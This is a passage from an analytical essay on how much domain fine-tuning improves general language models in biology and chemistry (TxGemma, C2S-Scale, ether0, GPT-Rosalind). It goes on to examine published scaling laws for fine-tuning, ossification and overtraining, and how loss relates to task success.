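| Binding strength (correlation) | 2B | −0.07 | 0.42 | +0.49 |
| Binding strength (correlation) | 9B | −0.04 | 0.52 | +0.56 |
| Binding strength (correlation) | 27B | 0.03 | 0.54 | +0.51 |
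| Retrosynthesis (% correct) | 2B | 0.0 | 28.7 | +28.7 |
| Retrosynthesis (% correct) | 9B | 0.1 | 9.7 | +9.6 |
| Retrosynthesis (% correct) | 27B | 0.0 | 8.4 | +8.4 |

Before fine-tuning, all three base models score at or near the floor. Gemma 2's pretraining seems to have included little of this material. Wang and colleagues searched its pretraining data for test-set items and found none for 77% of the tasks. Removing the overlapping items from the other tasks didn't significantly change TxGemma's scores.

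The gains are large, but they don't rise steadily with the size of the base. On the yes-no tasks, the smallest model appears to gain the most only because it starts below chance. An AUROC below 0.5 means a model tends to rank cases in the wrong order. On the blood-brain question, the smallest base scored 0.25, and reversing its answers would have given 0.75. If its starting point counts as 0.5, its average gain is 0.28, almost the same as the 27B model's. The gains can't be compared in log-odds, because the smallest base's score is negative after correcting for guessing.

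Over all the tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the tuned 27B model was significantly better than the 9B one, which was slightly better than the 2B one. But on the 25 yes-no tasks, the 27B model's average was only 0.02 higher than the 2B model's, though it has more than thirteen times as many parameters. In the earlier count, the overlap *O* is close to zero, so the gain is nearly equal to *L*, what the base can learn from the data. *L* seems to have risen only slightly with size. Pretraining may also have given the smaller models an advantage, because Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to imitate a larger model.

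Training varied too much from run to run to show that headroom in retrosynthesis shrinks with model size, though the first set of results seem to fit that pattern clearly. Wang and colleagues also trained a second set of models, using only datasets whose licences allow commercial use. Those models scored 31.6%, 4.1% and 28.1% on the same task, from the smallest to the largest. The 27B model's gain therefore more than tripled with a modest change in the training data, so either set alone could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about size.

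The base scores may also be too low. The test prompts contained ten solved examples, chosen because they resembled the test case. Similar molecules often behave alike, so copying the most common answer among the ten should often beat chance. The base models evidently made little use of the examples. Brief training on the answer format might have taught them to use the examples and given a fairer baseline.

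Another experiment avoids part of this problem by fine-tuning both models. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B and TxGemma 27B to predict from a drug's SMILES string whether a clinical trial would report serious adverse events. TxGemma matched Gemma with less than a tenth of the roughly 14,000 training examples. Its earlier training had taught it something about molecules that Gemma needed far more examples of the new task to learn. When the researchers added a written description of each trial, both models improved and TxGemma's lead shrank. They think the extra text reduced the molecule's influence. Gemma could presumably already use written descriptions well, so TxGemma's earlier training gave it less of an advantage.

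Specialisation lowered the 27B model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 75.4% to 53.6%. A chat version, trained on a mixture that was 70% general instruction data, scored 73.9% on MMLU but did about 11% worse than the main version on a typical drug task.

TxGemma beat the best specialist model on 26 of the 66 tasks, and either beat it or came within 10% of it on 50. On retrosynthesis, the specialist scored 41.5%, far ahead of TxGemma. Still, Gemma 2's near-chance scores before fine-tuning were a very poor guide to its performance afterwards. That is also a good reason to fine-tune a model before judging its biological risk, as OpenAI did with its open gpt-oss models.

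### Cell sentences and C2S-Scale

In *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) applied the Cell2Sentence method to larger models. Their C2S-Scale models range from 410 million to 27 billion parameters, with the smaller ones built on Pythia and the larger ones on Gemma 2. The training data contained over a billion tokens of cell sentences, biological text and labels. The models learned tasks such as naming a cell's type and writing a plausible cell sentence for a given type.

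*Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) reports that the tuned models improved with size up to 27 billion parameters. Whether headroom also grew depends on how the base models scored before tuning. If every base model scored zero on a task, the tuned score equals the gain, so headroom must have grown with size. Zero is a fair assumption for writing realistic cell sentences, since a general model has rarely seen thousands of gene names ranked by activity in one cell. The trend is weaker evidence about size because the models change from Pythia to Gemma 2 partway up the range, and Gemma 2 is a newer family that is better in other ways.

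The assumption is much weaker for naming cell types. Biology papers explain which genes are active in which cells, and a large text model could use that knowledge to recognise a cell from a list of gene names. In *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined raw expression data with a language model's numerical summaries of text about the genes. Their method could group cells and label them by type without training a new model. A stronger base model may therefore start with a higher score on this task and have less to gain from fine-tuning, even if its fine-tuned score is better.

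Fine-tuning on cell sentences doesn't guarantee a competitive model. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which language models of up to 13 billion parameters, tuned on cell sentences, did worse at naming cell types than scGPT, a specialist single-cell model. Cell2Sentence and C2S-Scale did much better against scGPT, but they needed large curated datasets and expensive multi-stage training. The amount and quality of the training data probably explain more of the difference than the size of the base model does.

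Google released the 27-billion-parameter model in October 2025. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that the model produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which experiments on living cells then confirmed. The result is promising, but measuring headroom would require giving untuned Gemma the same problem.

### ether0 and reinforcement learning on molecules

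TxGemma and C2S-Scale learned from correct answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, trained its chemistry model, ether0, mainly with reinforcement learning (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). The team started from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters, and did no continued pretraining on chemistry. They collected 640,730 problems, which included predicting the product of a reaction, proposing a molecule with a given formula and changing a molecule to make it more soluble. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction that a program can check.

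Reinforcement learning could teach the model little at first, because it works by comparing better and worse attempts at a problem, and the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored under 1% on many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on about 14,000 examples of R1's reasoning, shortened by Mistral. They kept the wrong answers, because at this stage they only wanted the model to reason about chemistry and finish with a valid SMILES string.

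They then trained seven separate copies with reinforcement learning, each on one kind of problem or a few related ones. They used the copies' correct answers to train a single model on all the kinds of problem, then gave that model a final round of reinforcement learning. The final round took four days on 384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 37,000 chip-hours. Accuracy improved substantially on every kind of task during the separate training, though it had often been very low beforehand.

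ether0 also helps separate the two explanations for the low starting scores. The team added only four tokens to Mistral's vocabulary, to mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end, and none of them stood for atoms or groups of atoms. A poorly suited tokenizer therefore didn't stop the model from learning to write molecules. It may have made learning slower, but a lack of relevant training was probably the greater obstacle.

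A comparison with a chemistry model trained from scratch suggests that starting from a base model trained on text can greatly reduce the domain data needed. The Molecular Transformer, which predicts reactions, had trained on nearly 480,000 reactions and scored 64.1% on ether0's test. ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 reactions. When Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's own set of about 60,000 reactions, it stayed below 30%, a score ether0 had passed after a tenth of the data. ether0 is far larger and used much more compute, so the saving was only in data, but that saving is valuable because laboratory results are expensive to collect.

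The scores may overstate some of the practical gains. The solubility checker uses a model's predictions rather than measurements, and a model trained against such a checker can learn its mistakes. During training, ether0 did begin to produce molecules with undesirable features on some open-ended tasks, and the team added a reward for better ones. The training also removed Mistral's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. Narayanan and colleagues used only one size of base model, so their results can't show whether headroom grows with size.

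### GPT-4b micro and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has taken two approaches to biology. One, described in *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), was to take a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and train it further, mostly on protein sequences, to produce GPT-4b micro. The data also included biological text and protein structures converted into tokens. Many of the proteins came with written descriptions and the sequences of related proteins, so that researchers could ask for a protein with particular properties.

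The biotechnology company Retro Biosciences used the model to redesign two proteins that help turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30% of the model's suggestions for the first protein worked better than the natural version, whereas fewer than 10% usually succeed in conventional screens. These laboratory results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but OpenAI doesn't say how the untuned model would have done. OpenAI does report that larger models trained on larger datasets did predictably better on protein tests during development. Model size and data increased together, so this doesn't isolate the effect of a larger base model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

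GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), is a full-size reasoning model for scientists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares a later version with its base, GPT-5.5, a general model far stronger than Gemma 2 or Mistral-Small.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (%) | Points | Log-odds |
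|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 | 27.5 | +2.4 | +0.12 |
| Genomics analysis | 20.4 | 21.6 | +1.2 | +0.07 |
| LifeSciBench | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 | +0.19 |
| Labwork Bench | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 | +0.31 |
| DNA sequence design | 13.8 | 13.6 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

LifeSciBench is a set of research tasks from working scientists, and Labwork Bench tests predictions of how changes to a laboratory procedure would affect the result. Gains are modest on four of the tests and absent on DNA design. A ceiling on scores can't explain this, because about three quarters of the possible marks on medicinal chemistry and genomics were still available.

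A plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5 had already learned most of what the extra training taught. Most of these tasks require a model to read about biology, plan an analysis and run it, and general models are already trained extensively in all three. The extra training may also have been light, in which case more of it might have produced a much larger gain. OpenAI calls it incremental and doesn't say how much data or compute it used.

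Part of the measured gain may come from fewer refusals rather than more knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on restricting who can use it. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the test questions, removing those refusals would raise the score. However, the scores don't reflect that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics test, which matters to a laboratory that pays per token.

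The DNA test is the only one of the five that depends mainly on raw sequences. The model has to redesign a random stretch of 3,000 DNA letters so that a particular protein, one that switches genes on or off, binds to it strongly. Specialised prediction models then compare its design with one from Ledidi, a simple and freely available design method. OpenAI used 50 starting sequences for each of 11 proteins, so the two scores differ by one design out of 550.

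GPT-5.5 may still have headroom for designing DNA, despite the lack of any gain. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained the model on this kind of task, and practice at reading papers and analysing datasets wouldn't necessarily help. Gemma 2 improved greatly on molecules once Google trained it on them. A fair measurement of GPT-5.5's headroom would require similar training on DNA.

### Whether general models are catching up

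General models have improved quickly on questions they can answer by reading, calculating and programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* gives scores on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, GPT-5.2 69.8% and GPT-5.4 73.2%. The first GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1%, which is 1.9 points above GPT-5.4, while general models had gained 12.1 points since GPT-5. The article doesn't name the base model for this first version, so the 1.9-point lead isn't a measure of headroom.

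Specialised tools have also become less useful to better models on some questions. Wang and colleagues connected Google's general Gemini models to 18 tools, including TxGemma and web search, and tested them on choosing the more promising of two drug candidates, written as SMILES strings. The tools raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 55.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro's from 58.4% to 65.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.5% without tools, about the same as the older models with them. With tools it scored 66.2%, a difference well within the sampling error on 1,001 questions.

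But choosing between molecules is easier than producing one. On multiple-choice questions about properties such as safety and scent, ether0 scored 50.1% and OpenAI's general model o1 scored 52.2%. On every kind of problem that required writing out a molecule or reaction, ether0 beat o1 and the other general models in the comparison. A general model can often rule out a bad option using chemistry it learned from text, but to write a correct molecule it has to get every atom and bond right, and text about chemistry gives it little practice at that. ether0 had also trained on the same kinds of problem. The general models were from 2025 or earlier, so its lead may be smaller now.

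The evidence from single-cell biology is less clear. *CellVerse* (2025) tested 14 general language models on questions about single-cell data and found both abilities and limitations. The questions were in natural language, which should suit a general model better than raw measurements would.

General models were still far behind on DNA design in June 2026. GPT-5.5's designs beat Ledidi's 13.8% of the time, and those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per question, beat them 16.5% of the time. Equal performance would be about 50%. Ledidi may have an advantage because it uses a prediction model to improve a sequence step by step, and prediction models are also used to judge the designs. A general model that could run such a method itself might do far better. That gain would come from tools rather than fine-tuning, and the model would be useful to a biologist without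 having learned much about DNA.

This test covers only one task, and direct comparisons between the 2026 frontier models and protein or DNA models still seem to be rare. The evidence so far shows general models catching up mostly on biology and chemistry tasks that take the form of language or code. They could also catch up on sequences if developers added more sequence data to general pretraining, as Alibaba did with mathematics and code in Qwen2.5. That would probably reduce headroom. Some scaling laws for fine-tuning are meant to estimate this effect from the distance between the pretraining data and the target data.

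## Scaling laws for fine-tuning

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average over many tokens of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Several teams have fitted scaling laws to fine-tuning, and their formulas have implications for whether headroom grows or shrinks, although the teams weren't trying to measure it.

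### Effective data

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures how much Python data pretraining on other data can replace. The researchers trained models of many sizes on Python alone, on English text and then Python, or on an equal mix of text and non-Python code and then Python. They define the effective data transferred as the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. In one example, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and the effective data transferred was about a thousand times that amount.

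They found that a simple formula fits this quantity:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here *D_T* is the effective data transferred, *D_F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters. The other three letters are constants fitted to the results.

| Pretraining data | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

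The formula holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most 10% of the data a model of that size would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss.

Effective data transferred rises with model size, and it is easy to mistake this for growing headroom. But *D_T* compares a pretrained model with one trained from scratch after both have trained on Python, so it measures what pretraining adds to fine-tuning. To find headroom, we have to compare the pretrained model before and after fine-tuning. The formula gives zero for a model with no fine-tuning data at all, so Hernandez and colleagues use a single character as a stand-in for the untuned model. In the low-data range nearly all of a model's effective data is *D_T*, and fine-tuning therefore multiplies it by

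$$\frac{D_T(D_F)}{D_T(1)} = \frac{k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta}}{k\,N^{\beta}} = D_F^{\alpha}$$

Fine-tuning on a million characters of Python multiplies the effective data by 12 for a model of any size pretrained on text. The multiplier is only 3.8 if half of the pretraining data was code in other languages. By this measure, headroom doesn't depend on the size of the base model, but it shrinks when more of the pretraining data is relevant to the task.

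The model pretrained on code has the smaller multiplier but still ends up ahead. Its pretraining gives it 11 times as much effective Python data as the text model before fine-tuning, and it still has about 3.5 times as much after fine-tuning on a million characters.

The figures of 12 and 3.8 depend on a long extrapolation, because a single character is five orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest dataset tested. Within the tested range, a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data multiplies effective data by 2.3 after pre-training on text and by 1.6 after pre-training on text and code, which is a smaller difference in the same direction.

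The English text probably contained some stray Python, which could have made the transfer from text look larger than it was. The untuned models performed as if Python made up about 0.3% of the text, so the team added that much more. If the stray Python had explained the result, this should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data grew by a factor of 4.5, so most of the measured transfer seems to have come from the English text.

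To convert effective data into loss, Hernandez and colleagues suggest substituting *D_T* into an older law for models trained from scratch. When data are the only constraint, that law has the form *L* ≈ (*c*/*D*)^γ, where *c* and γ are constants. The ratio of the tuned loss to the untuned loss is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{tuned}}}{L_{\text{untuned}}} = D_F^{-\alpha\gamma}$$

Model size cancels again, so fine-tuning cuts loss by the same proportion at every size. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so its absolute reduction is smaller. This step is speculative because the older law didn't fit the team's own from-scratch Python runs well.

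The formula implies more clearly that larger models need less fine-tuning data to reach a given level of effective transfer. After pretraining on text, β is about twice α, so a model ten times larger needs only about a hundredth of the data. After pretraining on text and code, β is about four times α, and the larger model needs roughly a nine-thousandth. Even where headroom stays constant, someone with a small dataset can therefore get much better performance by fine-tuning a larger base model.

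### Extra data on a stronger base

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied larger models, with 1 to 16 billion parameters, and supervised training instead of continued pretraining. They pretrained models on two languages, English with either German or Chinese, and then fine-tuned them for translation or for summarising news. Their law is

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

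*X* is either the model's size or the amount of its pretraining data, and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. *A*, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the previous law. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, so the fraction in front of it is the reducible loss.

Suppose a developer increases the fine-tuning data from *D*₁ to *D*₂. The loss removed is

$$\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}}\left(D_1^{-\beta} - D_2^{-\beta}\right)$$

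which falls as *X* rises. Dividing it by the reducible loss at *D*₁ gives the share removed:

$$1 - \left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^{\beta}$$

Because *X* cancels out, extra data remove the same share of reducible loss from a stronger base model as from a weaker one. The absolute reduction is smaller because the stronger model has less reducible loss to begin with. The table uses the values fitted for English-German translation, with all weights trained, to show the effect of increasing the data from 400,000 to 4 million examples.

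| Model size | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Loss removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.362 | 0.256 | 0.106 | 29% |
| 4B | 0.176 | 0.125 | 0.051 | 29% |
| 16B | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.025 | 29% |

The 16-billion-parameter model gains about a quarter as much as the smallest model. The trend depends on the unit used, as it does when choosing between percentage points and the share of errors removed.

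The constant share follows from the form of the law, and the evidence for that form is thin. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the two effects instead of multiplying them:

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Under the additive version, extra fine-tuning data remove the same amount of loss from every base model, which is a larger share of the remaining loss in a stronger one. The multiplicative version predicted held-out results better in both translation tasks, though mostly by small margins, and the additive version did better in summarisation. For model size in English-German translation, the average error was 0.0048 for the multiplicative version and 0.0079 for the additive one. For pretraining data in the same task, they were practically tied, at 0.0068 and 0.0069. The two versions imply different trends in headroom, and these experiments don't firmly establish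 which is right.

Neither version gives a loss for an untuned model, because both become infinite when *D* is zero. They describe how much an already fine-tuned model improves with additional fine-tuning data, which is only part of its headroom.

Fine-tuning headroom also depends on how the base model was improved. In English-German translation, doubling the model's size reduces the loss that extra fine-tuning data can remove by about 30%, while doubling its pretraining data reduces it by about 14%. Model size had the larger scaling exponent in all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues caution that pretraining data could matter more in creative tasks than in translation or summarisation.

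As in the Python experiments, a stronger base needs much less data to reach a given loss. With full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, doubling the model's size cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of between 5 and 11, depending on the task. For a model of fixed size, low-rank adapters gained less from additional examples than full fine-tuning did, and making the adapters bigger hardly helped. The gap between the two methods narrowed considerably in larger models.

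### Pre-learned data

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, wanted to predict which of many models would be best after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 30 models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples from each of three datasets. These covered English-Chinese translation, writing headlines for news stories, and FLAN, a mixture of instruction-following tasks. The team's law gives a base credit for what it learned in pretraining:

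$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

*D_l* is called the pre-learned data size, but the formula adds it to *D*^β, so the equivalent number of examples would be *D_l* raised to the power 1/β rather than *D_l* itself. *B* adjusts the starting loss, and all four constants are fitted separately for each model and task.

Unlike the previous law, this one has a value at *D* = 0, so it gives a formula for headroom. Write *L*₀ for the untuned loss, which is *B*/*D_l* + *E*. Subtracting the tuned loss gives

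$$H = L_0 - L(D) = (L_0 - E)\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{D_l + D^{\beta}}$$

The first factor is the most loss that unlimited fine-tuning data could remove, and the second is the share of that loss that *D* examples remove. More pre-learned data reduces both, because it lowers the untuned loss and means the new examples add less to what the model has learned. Headroom therefore shrinks unless *E*, the loss floor, also falls.

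In an invented example, *B* is 6, *E* is 1 and *D*^β is 4. A base with *D_l* = 2 starts at a loss of 4 and ends at 2, so its headroom is 2. A base with *D_l* = 4 starts at 2.5 and ends at 1.75, so its headroom is 0.75. If the better base also has a lower floor of 0.5 and starts at the same 2.5, its headroom rises to 1.0, which is still half the weaker base's.

A larger model may well have a lower floor, since it can represent more complicated patterns. It is less clear why adding relevant pretraining text would lower the floor much for a model of the same size. If this is right, headroom should hold up better when base models improve by getting larger than when developers add domain data to general pretraining, as Alibaba did with mathematics and code.

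Lin and colleagues publish every model's losses, so we can check the trend without relying on the formula. The table uses FLAN and two families of models, GPT-2 from OpenAI and OPT from Meta. It starts from the loss after 200 examples because the untuned losses are erratic. OPT 6.7B, for instance, has an untuned loss of 4.44, far worse than the smaller OPT models, and drops to 2.02 after 200 examples. The last column assumes a loss floor of 1.0 for every model, which is only a guess.

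| Base model | Loss after 200 examples | Loss after 1.6 million | Loss removed | Share of loss above 1.0 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 4.39 | 1.79 | 2.60 | 77% |
| GPT-2 354M | 3.78 | 1.61 | 2.17 | 78% |
| GPT-2 774M | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 76% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 3.31 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 76% |
| OPT 350M | 3.20 | 1.66 | 1.54 | 70% |
| OPT 1.3B | 2.45 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 65% |
| OPT 2.7B | 2.34 | 1.58 | 0.76 | 57% |
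| OPT 6.7B | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.32 | 32% |

Fine-tuning removes less loss with every increase in model size, on all three datasets and in all three model families that the team tested at four sizes. The share of loss removed is nearly constant for GPT-2, as Zhang and colleagues' law predicts, but falls steeply for OPT.

The results for the largest OPT model, with 6.7B parameters, are suspicious. After 1.6 million examples, it had a higher loss on FLAN than the smallest OPT. On translation, its loss was almost twice as high, 1.74 against 0.88. Larger models generally ended ahead in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so something probably went wrong in training the 6.7B model. Without that model, OPT's share still falls, from 70% to 57%.

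Lin and colleagues observed that stronger models reach the steepest part of their learning curve earlier than weaker ones. In the formula, increasing only the pre-learned data, *D_l*, moves that part later, so the other constants must also change in a stronger model. It is therefore risky to predict a future base's headroom by raising *D_l* alone.

### Slow starts

The older laws also don't account for a pattern that Lin and colleagues found: loss often falls slowly at first and then faster as the fine-tuning dataset grows. When the smallest GPT-2 was fine-tuned on translation, going from 200 to 3,200 examples lowered its loss by 0.32, from 3.08 to 2.76. The next sixteenfold increase, to 51,200 examples, lowered it by 1.04. A developer who tested the model with only 3,200 examples and assumed diminishing returns from there would have badly underestimated the headroom.

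Unlike the new formula, the older ones can't reproduce the slow start, because on logarithmic axes their curves can only flatten out as data increase. The new formula's average error across the models and datasets was about a fifth of the older formula's, with the same number of fitted constants. Most models entered the steep phase once their loss fell below about 2.2, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

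Their method for choosing between base models uses this pattern. It fine-tunes each candidate on ever smaller subsets of the data, keeps the results that lie on a straight line, and extends the line to the full dataset. With 1/256 of the data, it chose models that on average closed more than 95% of the gap between the worst candidate and the best. It becomes less reliable when the data are so scarce that every result comes from the slow phase.

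Ranking the candidates by their untuned loss worked far worse. The correlation with the final results was 0.07 for translation and negative for the other two datasets. The models tokenize text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare and may partly explain the poor result.

### The transfer gap

A law from Epoch AI describes how much headroom would survive unlimited general pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of one model, Pythia 2.8B, and fine-tuned each on small amounts of five kinds of text. He fitted the results with

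$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where *p* is the number of pretraining steps and *f* is the number of fine-tuning tokens. As pretraining continues, the term with *p* vanishes and *G* remains. Barnett calls *G* the transfer gap. It is large when the pretraining text is a poor substitute for text from the target domain.

In the exact version of the law, *f* + 1 takes the place of *f*, so that it also covers an untuned model. Headroom is then

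$$H = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\left(1 - (f+1)^{-\beta}\right)$$

Longer pretraining shrinks the first factor but can't reduce it below *G*. The table gives the fitted gaps with their 95% confidence intervals. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how much loss 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning (the most Barnett used) would remove after unlimited pretraining.

| Fine-tuning text | Transfer gap *G* | 95% interval | Remaining headroom |
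|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2.34–3.05 | 1.48 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.95–1.98 | 0.77 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.44–0.86 | 0.40 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.44 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.06 |

Under the fitted law, headroom between the first Pythia checkpoint and the last fell by about 65% on the fictional encyclopedia and 96% on the mathematics papers. The encyclopedia contains biographies of people in an invented world, which a language model wrote for the study, so Pythia could not learn about them from any amount of ordinary text. The mathematics papers were also new, but Pythia had trained on a lot of similar writing.

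This supports the idea that private or new information, possibly including Bridgewater's labels, keeps its value as base models improve. But the estimates don't simply follow the distance between the fine-tuning text and the pretraining data. Pythia's pretraining data included the Enron emails, yet the gap for the emails is more than three times the gap for the mathematics papers.

The cat genome's gap is surprisingly small, considering how little DNA resembles English. Barnett suggests that the sequence has little structure for a model to learn, since its fitted loss floor is very high. Another possible reason is the tiny amount of data, because a model can't learn much about genomes from 1,100 tokens. General models gained a great deal in biology when Google trained them on millions of records, so a small gap at this scale isn't evidence that a field has little headroom.

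The intervals also understate the uncertainty in the gaps, because they assume that the formula is right. A version of the formula without the loss floor *E* predicted the encyclopedia results equally well. Barnett speculates that the gap falls as models grow, which would shrink headroom further, but he tested only one model size.

### Ossification and overtraining

In all of these laws, more pretraining lowers the loss after fine-tuning, even where it reduces the gain from fine-tuning. But in some experiments, pretraining has raised the final loss. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data was plentiful, their small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained on Python alone. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times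 as much data as a model of their size could normally use.

The researchers call this ossification and suggest that pretraining can leave the weights hard to adapt. Fine-tuning still improved the models, so headroom was positive, but for a small model with enough domain data, fine-tuning an existing base may not be the best option. Different training settings might have prevented the problem, and the researchers note that large models may behave differently.

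*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) reports a related effect from varying the length of pretraining. The researchers took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on conversations to make them follow instructions. The untuned model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

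Longer pretraining therefore raised the base model's scores and lowered the fine-tuned model's, and both changes reduce headroom. But the effect depended on the task. When fine-tuned to answer questions about images, OLMo-1B kept improving on that task with longer pretraining, and only some of its other abilities got worse.

Springer and colleagues explain the decline with what they call progressive sensitivity. They pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. If *L*(*T*) is the base's loss on general text after *T* tokens and Δ(*T*) is the damage that fine-tuning does to it, the loss afterwards is

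$$L_{\text{after}}(T) = L(T) + \Delta(T)$$

With more pretraining, the base model's loss *L* falls quickly at first and then slowly, while the damage from fine-tuning, Δ, keeps rising. Their sum starts to rise when Δ grows faster than *L* falls. This happens earlier in pretraining if fine-tuning makes larger changes to the weights. A developer can delay it by fine-tuning more gently, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

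Overtraining eventually becomes inevitable in a mathematical analysis of a simplified linear model. The model learns useful features one after another during pretraining and becomes more sensitive as it does so. Penalising large changes during fine-tuning postpones the decline but somewhat reduces performance on the new task. Real language models aren't linear, so the analysis shows how the effect could arise but not when to expect it.

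The decline in fine-tuned performance after very long pretraining may not affect many of the models people fine-tune. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B showed no decline at 3 trillion, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 17 trillion tokens to show it. Qwen2.5 1.5B had about 12,000 tokens per parameter and still gained almost 15 points on MATH from continued pretraining. It might have gained more with less initial pretraining, but heavy pretraining hadn't stopped it from learning.

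Another weakness of the OLMo-1B result is that its checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as number of training tokens. The experiments on small models removed this difference and still found progressive sensitivity, but those models had at most 90 million parameters.

### From loss to task success

Users care whether a model completes a task, which loss measures only indirectly. A gradual trend in loss can look very different when performance is measured as a success rate.

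Suppose that a task has one acceptable answer, 100 tokens long, and that the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The chance of producing the whole answer is then

$$p = e^{-100\ell}$$

Suppose also that the loss floor is zero and fine-tuning always removes 20% of the loss, so headroom is a constant share of reducible loss. The table shows the results for four base models, from weakest to strongest.

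| Loss before | Loss after | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.03 | +0.03 | +2.00 |
| 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.67 | 1.83 | +1.16 | +1.01 |
| 0.010 | 0.008 | 36.8 | 44.9 | +8.1 | +0.34 |
| 0.002 | 0.0016 | 81.9 | 85.2 | +3.3 | +0.24 |

The gain in log-odds falls steadily as the base improves, while the gain in points rises and then falls. The published gains on MATH followed a similar pattern, so their decline in log-odds could have happened even if fine-tuning had kept removing the same share of loss. The calculation is too simple to establish this, because a mathematics problem has many correct solutions and some tokens matter far more than others.

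It also shows why small reductions in loss can matter. Going from the second base model to the third lowers loss by 0.04 and raises the success rate before fine-tuning from under 1% to 37%. The jump would be sharper on a longer task.

Performance on real tasks follows loss less neatly than this. Zhang and colleagues compared their models' perplexity with automatic ratings of the translations and summaries, and the two usually agreed closely. But when they varied model size in English-German translation and trained every weight, the correlation was only −0.18, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Loss improved most with model size in this same setting, so the law fitted there may predict translation quality poorly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that linear scaling laws closely fitted downstream task scores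 in only 39% of cases.

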